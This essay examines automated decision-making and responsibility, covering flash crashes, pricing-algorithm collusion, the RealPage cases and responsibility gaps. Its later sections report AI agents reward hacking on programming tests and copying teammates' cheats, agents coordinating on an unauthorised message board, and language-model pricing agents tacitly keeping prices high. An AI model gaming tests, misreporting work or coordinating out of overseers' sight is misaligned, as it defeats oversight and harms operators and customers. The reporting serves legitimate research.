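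The thermostat is harder to classify. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known how the heater worked. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of software trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished program generally does not, because training has stopped. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

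If the test includes the designer, it cannot separate agents from tools. A hammer together with its maker would pass, because a carpenter who needed to drive larger nails would buy a larger hammer, and a toolmaker would supply it. But the wider test does show where the adapting happens, which helps in deciding whom to question. With a thermostat, people do the adapting, so someone who wants to know why it behaves as it does should ask them. With a trained system, much of the adapting happens inside an automated process, and the people who ran it may not know what policy came out.

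An Enactor on its own fails the test. When its updates stopped working in the October outage, it had no other method to try. Fixed repricing rules also fail. In 2011 a bookseller on Amazon used a program that set the price of a book about flies at 1.27 times a rival's price. The rival's program was following the bookseller's price in turn, and the listing reached $23,698,655.93, as Hayles recounts in *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms* (2015). The price rose beyond what anyone would pay because the rule took no account of buyers. A pricing program that learns from its sales would pass while it kept learning but fail if the seller froze its policy after a trial period.

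An AI agent built on a language model is usually no longer being trained, but it can read a message saying that a tool now works differently and change its plan within the same task. This is much more like informing a person than retraining a program. Experiments are needed to establish how reliably AI agents do this, and the results may vary by task.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds in the best possible way to every change, which no real company does. The procedure also fails when two agents share a goal. In their example, a robot helps a human whose preferences it is trying to satisfy, and the procedure attributes all the decisions to a single agent, so it couldn't help anyone divide the blame between the robot and the human.

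What counts as a decision also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. If the model leaves out a decision but includes its immediate effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. An investigator who forgot to include the head of pricing could therefore conclude that the software had set the prices by itself. This seems to be the paper's most important warning about responsibility, since companies have an interest in leaving such people out of the model.

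Passing the test is also a long way from being answerable. The mouse passes, and nobody expects a mouse to justify itself.

### What counts as a consequential decision

A decision here is a selection among possible actions. The system must have had more than one action available, and its inputs or settings must have determined which one it took. Doing nothing can be one of the actions, as when software does not block a suspicious payment. The system does not have to deliberate. A protective device that can either disconnect a power line or leave it connected makes a decision each time it checks the current, although an engineer made the more interesting decision when choosing the current at which it disconnects.

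It is harder to say whether a risk score is a decision. *What rules?* discusses predictive policing, in which software marks some areas as more dangerous than others but a commander still assigns the patrols. A sensible test is whether the patrols would have gone to a different area if the software had marked that one instead. If they would have, the software in effect made the decision. If the commander weighs the score against other information and often departs from it, the score is advice. One would need to know how often she departs from it, which her job title doesn't show.

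The type of action does not always indicate whether a decision will have important effects, for example on someone's money or safety. An Enactor's edits are routine and almost never matter to anyone, but one of them helped cut off a service that thousands of companies relied on. For purposes such as record-keeping, it makes more sense to classify actions by their possible effects than by their usual ones.

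Recommendations on a video site are a borderline case. A single suggestion changes almost nothing, but Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that recommender systems can contribute to what he calls digital addiction. His example is a system trained to maximise the time people spend watching. If it does this by getting them to act against goals they have chosen on reflection, such as sleeping or studying, it is working against them, even if no one intended it to.

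Crook adds an explanation of why people may not notice. He rates systems on eight dimensions of agency, including autonomy, learning and having a body. People recognise agents largely by their bodies, self-started movement and continuity over time, and a recommender system scores poorly on most of these. It scores well on pursuing a goal and fairly well on learning, the traits that make an opponent hard to deal with. But a list of videos doesn't prompt the caution that a runner feels on meeting a growling dog. Crook's explanation is a plausible hypothesis, but his ratings are rough estimates, and his account of recognition rests on research into how people perceive objects rather than on studies of people using video sites.

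Even specialists can find this influence hard to see. Other researchers had proposed making a recommender safer by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues noticed that if developers build the model from past clicks, it will already reflect how people's opinions shifted in response to what they saw. The system's policy would then still depend on how its recommendations change people. The original diagram of the system did not show this dependence.

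It seems best, then, to call the recommendation policy consequential and not to worry about each suggestion. The company's decision to make watching time the goal affects millions of people, and someone there can explain it.

### Four ways a decision can go unobserved

A decision is unobserved if someone who needs to know about it does not see it in time to respond. That person may be the one affected, the operator or a regulator, and one of them may see a decision that the others do not.

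A person affected by an algorithm's decision may never learn of it. Hayles, drawing on the journalist Scott Patterson, describes special types of order that American stock exchanges offered to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second. Exchanges often paid a small rebate to the trader whose offer had been waiting and charged a small fee to the one who accepted it. The special orders could stay hidden at the front of the queue while prices moved. Other firms repeatedly traded against these orders and paid the fee. They could see the charge but could not know that a hidden order had caused it.

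An algorithm can also act too fast for its operator to review each decision. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and rebounded within minutes, high-frequency traders bought and sold 27,000 futures contracts in fourteen seconds. No one at those firms could have considered each trade. According to Hayles, many of the firms became alarmed and switched their programs off. That was almost the only decision they could still make, and it left fewer buyers in a falling market.

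Some decisions leave no record that outsiders can use. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, wanted to know whether trading programs had caused a large number of sudden price movements in 2007 and 2008. Their American market data timed trades only to the nearest second and did not mark orders placed by software, although the German exchange Xetra had introduced such a marker. The trading firms presumably knew what their own programs had done, but an outsider using the market data could not tell a program's order from a person's.

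Other decisions can be seen individually but still escape notice because their importance appears only in aggregate. On 15 October 2014, the yield on American government bonds plunged and recovered within twelve minutes, starting at 9:33 a.m. Five public bodies investigated and found no single cause. In *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, Levine, Hale and Floridi (2017) counted very brief crashes and spikes in individual shares. They found thirteen in the three minutes after the stock market opened at 9:30, spread across eleven shares, so somebody watching any one of those shares would have seen nothing remarkable. Over the previous ten weekdays, the same three minutes had averaged 2.5 such events and never had more than five.

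Levine and colleagues suggest that investors' programs detected the instability in shares and moved into government bonds. This is possible, but the evidence comes from a single morning. Something else may have disturbed both markets, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot show cause and effect. The cluster is real, and finding it required counting.

### Infrastructure, breakdown and opacity

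Most infrastructure goes unnoticed without anyone hiding it. In *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (1999), Star called it "mundane to the point of boredom", a matter of plugs, standards and forms. She listed nine properties of infrastructure, which *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (2020) summarises. Infrastructure sits inside other structures, supports tasks invisibly, and becomes visible when it breaks. Experienced users take it for granted, and new parts inherit the strengths and limits of the old.

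The October outage fits this description well, since people who had never heard of DynamoDB learned that their doorbells depended on it. Star's point also counts against making every automated decision visible to everyone. A database would be useless if its users had to consider each change of address. The aim has to be to let particular people see particular decisions when they need to.

Star also insisted that infrastructure is relational, meaning that the same thing is infrastructure for some people and not for others. A staircase is unremarkable to most visitors and a barrier to someone in a wheelchair. This limits the idea that breakdown makes things visible. When a benefit system wrongly stops one person's payment, the agency sees the software running and the other payments going out, and only the claimant has reason to suspect an error. People notice outages because they affect many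 people at once, but an error that affects people one at a time, especially people with little influence, can continue for years.

People who notice an algorithm's decision may still not understand how it was made. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. First, a company or government may keep the workings secret. Second, most people lack the technical skill to read the workings even when they are available. Third, because of how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates, even skilled people with full access can struggle to follow how the system reached its result.

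The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A regulator or court can order a company to disclose what it has kept secret, and an expert can explain code to people who cannot read it. Neither step is enough when the trained system itself is hard to understand. *What rules?* gives the example of Google Photos, which labelled pictures of some Black people as gorillas. Google had the expertise and full access to the system, yet it reportedly dealt with the problem by removing the category.

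Burrell's distinction concerns whether people can understand a decision, while the four ways of being unobserved concern whether they can see that it was made. Someone who receives a letter refusing her a loan has observed the decision, even if the scoring behind it is opaque. A search engine could publish its whole ranking formula, and a shopkeeper might still not notice that his shop had dropped to the fourth page. Someone investigating a complaint should therefore find out separately who could see the decision and who could understand it.

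### Price movements too fast for people

Perhaps the best-known evidence that software had moved beyond human supervision comes from the stock market. After the 2010 flash crash, the data company Nanex searched trading records for similar, smaller events. Its founder then joined the physicist Neil Johnson and others in a larger study, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

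Johnson and colleagues counted an event whenever a share's price moved at least ten times in the same direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. In data from 2006 to 2011 they found 18,520 events, more than ten per trading day. Levine and colleagues report that most were over too quickly for a person to act. Johnson's group also found that events became much more numerous as durations fell below human response times. In a 2012 version of the work, which Hayles discusses, the group interpreted this as a shift from a market of people and machines to a "new all-machine phase". To explain it, they proposed that programs acting at such speed have only a few strategies to choose from, so many of them do the same thing at once and set off feedback.

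Hayles also cites Nanex's annual counts, which rose from 254 in 2006 to 4,065 in 2008, and attributes the rise to new American rules for routing orders between exchanges. The timing fits, but Braun and colleagues found that the events surged in September and October 2008, during the financial crisis, so the rules can hardly explain the whole rise.

The speed of a price move does not show that programs were reacting to one another. An exchange keeps a book of waiting offers at various prices. A market order trades immediately at the best price available, and if it uses up the offers at that price, it moves on to worse ones. A single large order, which a person can send with one click, can therefore move the price through many levels faster than anyone could react.

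Braun and colleagues tested this possibility on 5,529 events in the shares of large American companies in 2007 and 2008. They looked for the largest single jump in the best quoted price during each event. In 57 percent of the crashes and 60 percent of the upward spikes, one jump of at least 0.5 percent accounted for much of the movement. In 40 percent of the crashes and 45 percent of the spikes, one jump met the 0.8 percent criterion by itself. They attributed these jumps to single market orders and concluded that their analysis did not support Johnson's interpretation.

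This objection is good but has limits. Timestamps accurate only to the second are crude for events that last less than a second. Braun and colleagues also called an order "large" if it moved the quoted price a lot, so an ordinary order would qualify if few offers were waiting. Their comparison of two companies suggests this happened. Goldman Sachs, whose order book had many empty price levels, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple, whose order book was densely filled, had nine.

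Thomas Guhr, one of Braun's co-authors, later returned to this point with two new colleagues. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) studied 100 heavily traded American shares in each of 2014 and 2021, using timestamps in thousandths of a second for 2014 and billionths for 2021. It found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from 28 January 2021, when 492 events occurred during a rush to buy certain shares that many investors had bet against. Of those events, 444 were in American Airlines.

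In both years, the gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event began, and the largest jumps coincided with small trading volumes. Events clustered just after the regular session opened and just after it closed. Henrichs and colleagues infer that events usually occur because traders cancel waiting offers, which creates a brief shortage, and a market order then sets off the movement. People and programs can both cancel offers, so on this account it does not matter which kind of trader was involved. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the study used prices and trades and did not observe who placed or cancelled the orders. Henrichs and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms.

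Studies that separate types of trader suggest that high-frequency firms can worsen price shocks. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, find no evidence that these firms trigger the shocks, but find that they make them worse by trading in the same direction. They also show that results depend heavily on how researchers define a shock. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* also concludes that high-frequency traders use up waiting offers when the market most needs them, even when the exchange is rewarding them for supplying offers, and that slower traders supply offers instead. A research note by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), using eighteen months of British data from 2014 and 2015, finds that firms trading mainly for clients, some with similarly fast technology, appeared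 to drive the movements.

Johnson and colleagues were therefore right that the events are frequent and too fast for people, but most of them can probably happen without programs reacting to one another. Whatever the cause, the movement is over before an operator can step in. Prices also do not always return to where they were. In Braun and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the events had almost reversed after one trade, while some 30 percent had recovered by less than a fifth even after many more. The cause matters a great deal for responsibility, because an exchange or regulator can question the sender of a single large order, but there may be no such person if the movement came from many programs responding to each other.

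### Six cases compared

The table below applies the causal test and the conditions for being answerable to six cases. "Adapts" means the thing would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects and it had a chance to learn of this.

| Case | Does it adapt? | Can it answer? | Can it make amends? | Who answers if it cannot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not by itself; its designers would | No | No | The maker for the design, the building's owner for its use |
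| Address-record Enactor | Not by itself; AWS's engineers rewrite it | No; its logs show what it did but give no reasons | No | AWS |
| Fixed repricing rule | No; it follows the rival's price whatever buyers do | No | No | The seller who adopted the rule |
| Learning pricing program | Yes, while it keeps learning | No | No | The seller for using it, the developer for how it learns |
| AI agent | Often, within a task, if it learns of the change | Partly; people must check its explanations | Only with the operator's money and permission | The operator for using it, the developer for its training |
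| Corporation | Yes | Yes, through its employees | Yes | It answers for itself, though a court may have to compel it |

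## Outcomes that no single algorithm decides

A rule that prices a product just below a rival's is easy to predict as long as a person sets the rival's price. If the rival also uses a rule, the two can produce prices that neither seller would expect from its own rule. A *joint outcome* is a result that several agents produce by interacting but that none of them selected.

Joint outcomes are common and often harmless. Navigation apps may send so many drivers down a clear side street at once that it jams. Some joint outcomes are welcome, as when shops' repricing programs undercut one another until customers pay less than any shop intended to charge.

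### Errors, plans and joint outcomes

If a thermostat's sensor sticks at 15 degrees, the heating stays on and the house gets too hot. The error lies in one component, so an engineer can find it by testing the sensor alone and fix it by replacing the sensor. In a joint outcome, every component may pass such a test, because the problem comes from how the components combine.

The case is different when several people agree on an outcome beforehand and use software to carry it out. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, with fixing prices. He and other sellers had agreed what to charge and then used pricing software to set their prices accordingly. Topkins agreed to plead guilty.

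AWS's October outage was somewhere between an error and a joint outcome. No single program had failed, but AWS owned all the programs and had a purpose for the whole system, so it could treat the way they combined as a design fault and fix it. When competing firms own the programs, usually nobody has designed the whole system or is responsible for fixing it.

### Feedback, similarity and tight coupling

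In a feedback loop like those in AWS's outage, a disturbance that gets larger with each pass keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it, while one that gets smaller dies away.

Programs can also do damage by reacting alike, even if none of them monitors the others. In August 2007 several hedge funds that used computers to choose shares lost heavily over a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), suggested that one or more funds had sold a large portfolio in a hurry. In their account, other funds held similar shares because they used similar models, and they sold too when the prices fell. Khandani and Lo inferred this from a simulated strategy, not from the funds' own records, so their explanation remains a good but unconfirmed hypothesis.

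Whether people can interrupt such a process depends largely on how much slack it has. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this point in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

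Perrow classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators don't expect and can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last with little delay and little room for substitutes, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have weeks to sort out a muddle between departments. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow expected serious accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called these accidents "normal" because the system's structure makes them unavoidable, even if they are rare. He also warned that safety devices add new interactions, as AWS's rollback pointer did.

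Andrew Hopkins argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that poor management explained even Perrow's main example, since warnings from earlier trouble had not reached the people who needed them. The objection matters because calling an accident inevitable makes it easier for managers to avoid questions. Perrow's two properties still help identify where operators will have no time to respond, and a stock exchange full of trading programs has both.

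### The book that cost $23 million

The 2011 price spiral on Amazon is simple enough to work out by hand. The biologist Michael Eisen described it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) after a colleague tried to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* for their laboratory. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones each cost more than $1.7 million. Eisen watched the prices and inferred the rules behind them. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

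One full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, a rise of about 26.8 percent. Starting from the cheaper copy's price on the first day, the two rules give the following, to the nearest thousand dollars:

| | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First day | $1,730,000 | $2,198,000 |
| One round later | $2,194,000 | $2,788,000 |
| Two rounds later | $2,783,000 | $3,537,000 |
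| Ten rounds later | $18,652,000 | $23,699,000 |

The figures match the prices Eisen saw, including the peak on 18 April.

Neither rule would have caused the price spiral alone. Against a competitor who always charged $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06, and both would have stayed there. Together, the two rules push prices up whenever their factors multiply to more than one. With profnath's rule unchanged, any mark-up by bordeebook above about 0.17 percent would have been enough, though prices would have climbed more slowly with a smaller mark-up.

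Each rule also made some commercial sense, though neither set an upper limit on the price. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer at a price that would cover getting the book from someone else.

The sellers had plenty of time to notice. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. If the climb had begun at about that level, it would have taken about 51 rounds to reach the peak, or seven weeks at one round a day. The coupling was loose enough for a person to intervene on any of those days, but apparently nobody was checking the prices.

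### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the stock market, similar feedback took minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote its main passages and add their own analysis of trading records.

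Traders were already nervous that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. E-Minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, so traders use them to bet on, or insure against, movements in the whole market. The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

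Such a rule makes sense if heavy trading means many buyers. In this case, much of the volume came from high-frequency firms, which bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. The official report found that these firms traded 27,000 contracts in fourteen seconds, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This rapid reselling raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster.

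A simple calculation illustrates the loop. Suppose other traders account for a steady volume *V* each minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times in all. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, it will sell 0.09 × (*V* + *ks*) in the next. With *k* = 1, its sales settle at about 0.10*V*. With *k* = 5, they settle at about 0.16*V*, roughly two-thirds higher. If *k* were above 11, its sales would keep growing until it ran out of contracts. The real market was more complicated, but the effect runs in the same direction.

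By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day, and the price had dropped 5.1 percent in thirteen minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

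The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares, because some traders bought E-Minis cheaply and sold the corresponding shares. Many of those shares kept falling after the E-Mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points, which briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

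Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash but made it worse. These firms were much more likely than traditional market makers to take the last hundred contracts on offer at a given price, just before the price moved. The finding agrees with the official report, but the report is not independent confirmation because its account of the trigger drew partly on an early version of the same analysis.

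Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit." This remains broadly true, although American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, who had used software on the day of the crash to place large sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Sarao intended to mislead other traders, and the mutual fund company intended to sell, but neither seems to have intended a crash. People can still question both of them, for example by asking the company why it used a program that ignored the price.

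### Programs that learn to charge more

When programs learn to keep prices high, customers may never suspect anything because the prices look ordinary, whereas a book priced at $23 million or a share priced at a few cents looks wrong to anyone who sees it.

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when independent pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the idea to about 2015 and says that *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, made it a subject of heated discussion.

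Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two firms that sold similar products and had the same costs. Each firm used a program of a simple kind known as Q-learning. The program kept a table of estimated long-run profits, with a row for every combination of the firms' last prices and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, but it also tried prices at random, often at first and then less and less. After each round it revised the estimate for the price it had charged:

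new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ (0.95 in the main experiments) sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs could not send each other messages, and no instruction mentioned cooperation.

The pairs typically ended up with profits between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the profit under competition and 1 is the profit a monopoly would make. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then raised their prices back to the old level within a few rounds. The first cut was unprofitable because this punishment cost the program more than the extra sales brought in. Cartel members deter each other from undercutting in the same way, but nobody had written the punishment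 into these programs' code.

The experiment has limits. The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which is over two thousand years at one price a day, although a seller could first train a program in a simulation. With four firms, the score fell from about 0.85 to 0.56. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) argued that results of this sort may come from programs that stop exploring too early and never discover that a lower price would earn more. If so, at least some of these results should not be called collusion, although customers still pay the high price.

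Evidence from real markets is harder to get. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby, but not at those without. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from changes in how often and how quickly they altered their prices, so they may have misclassified some. Still, an effect that appears only when both stations use the software is what one would expect from a joint outcome, and it is hard to explain by better demand forecasting alone.

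### Language models as sellers

AI agents don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds, because a language model has learned something about business in training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested pairs of agents in a market like Calvano's. The agents ran on GPT-4, now an old model. Each was given past prices and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn.

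The agents charged more than the competitive price without any instruction to collude, and small differences in the wording of their instructions substantially affected their prices. One set of instructions warned them not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and another reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually brings more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first wording. The written plans of agents given that wording also contained more concerns about price wars. A manager could easily write either instruction without thinking about collusion.

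Most such experiments use two nearly identical agents in a very simple market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether the high prices would survive among businesses as varied as real ones, and finds that differences in patience make them harder to sustain. Suppose, for example, that each firm earns 10 a day at the high price, while a firm that undercuts earns 18 for one day and then 5 a day in the price war that follows. If a firm values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, keeping the high price is worth 10/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 18 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price is better only if δ is at least 8/13, or about 0.62. A firm with δ = 0.9 would keep it, but a competitor with δ = 0.5 would undercut and start the price war.

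This is only partly reassuring, because variety can't be taken for granted. Two shops that buy the same pricing service may well have the same model, instructions and patience. Agents can also avoid competition without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which simulated firms run by language models divided the products between them so that each specialised. The firms had a memory of past rounds but no direct way to communicate. Some large companies are already moving towards AI pricing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI determines some of its domestic fares.

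### Competition law and the RealPage cases

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a prosecutor has to show some kind of agreement. A petrol station owner can legally match a high price across the road and hope that the rival station does not change its price. In 1962 the lawyer Donald Turner gave a good reason for allowing this: a court could hardly order a firm to set prices as if its rivals did not exist.

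This approach works badly for learning programs. Customers of Calvano's two firms pay almost what a cartel would charge, yet the owners could truthfully say that they had never spoken and had asked their programs only to make money. It also makes little sense to ask whether the programs promised each other anything, because they are not social agents.

The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed prohibiting certain kinds of pricing program, such as those that punish a rival for cutting its price. Programs are easier to test for this behavior than human managers, because an investigator can feed a program a rival's price cut and record its response, as Calvano and colleagues did, but cannot reliably find out what a manager would have done. But competitive firms also match their rivals' price cuts, so a test would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition.

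The largest litigation so far has not had to settle this question, because it concerns dealings between companies. RealPage, a Texas firm, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords supplied confidential data on leases, renewals and occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors. It also alleges that rules called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up, that landlords discussed pricing strategies at user meetings, and that both they and RealPage knew the product would align prices. If this is accurate, the high rents were much closer to a shared plan than to an unplanned result of separate decisions, even if the landlords never contacted each other privately.

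RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025), and a judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). When the software recommends a rent, it may now use only the landlord's own data and public information, with narrow exceptions. RealPage can still train its models on competitors' confidential data if the data is at least twelve months old and does not come from active leases. It may not make it harder for landlords to reject a recommendation. Landlords who want the software to accept recommendations automatically must each set their own limits, and any cap on rent decreases must be matched by an equal cap on increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

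The settlement's terms remove the shared confidential data at the centre of the complaint, so a critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025) seems too harsh in saying that the settlement gives algorithmic price-fixing a green light. But the terms leave a large gap. Calvano's programs needed only each other's posted prices, which are public, so two landlords' learning programs could keep rents high without confidential data.

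Other cases have secured more money. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters who had sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several states are still pursuing RealPage themselves. Around the start of October a judge refused to dismiss their case (Nguyen, 2026, *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win* (2026) reports that one of the landlords, LivCor, has agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' confidential data.

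States have also passed new laws. California's, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm" that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids firms from using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing another firm to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier for lawsuits to get past the first stage. The law still requires an agreement or coercion, so it probably wouldn't cover programs that learn separately.

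New York went further and banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. RealPage sued. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked enforcement after finding the company "marginally" likely to show that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. The state has asked the court to reconsider. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that the company opposes the request and that the order covers only part of the law. If courts ultimately rule that a recommended rent is protected speech, legislators may find it easier to regulate how landlords use recommendations than what the software can recommend.

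### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents that share their work can pick up habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how they pick up reward hacking, a form of cheating in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

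In Vaid's experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' latest submissions, where software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A third of the agents had cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this early cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

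Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the file still cheated. The label "accepted" probably works as permission, since agents copied the same code more often when it had that label. But a cheat in the file also shows how to pass a test that every honest solution fails, which would explain why agents still copy rejected cheats.

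To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the others rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent of the time for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on labels, because after the first round chance no longer determined who had a cheating neighbour. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

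Each agent chose its own cheat, but the spread of cheating was a joint outcome because it depended on the shared file, the faulty test and what the other agents had done. No agent set out to corrupt the team. An operator that tested each agent alone would have seen a cheating rate of 7 percent and had little reason to expect 94 percent.

It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Vaid used only programming problems, planted the first cheat in most experiments, and ran most experiments on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

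Agents can also coordinate on purpose. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents communicated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. About 1,200 agents used the board from separate test environments, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). Where those agents discussed an aim and worked towards it together, the result was closer to the poster sellers' arrangement on Amazon, except that no person had agreed to it. Such deliberate coordination is not a joint outcome in the strict sense.

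## Whether responsibility can go missing

Calvano's two pricing programs learned to keep prices high although nobody had told them to. If two real sellers used such programs with no idea what the programs would learn, customers would still want to know who was responsible for the high prices. Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible in cases like this.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

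The name for this problem comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the way people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and this gives her control over it. She is therefore responsible for any harm she causes by using it as instructed, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something outside the manual. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

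Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. With some learning machines, nobody has enough knowledge of a particular outcome, or enough control over it.
3. So nobody is responsible for that outcome.

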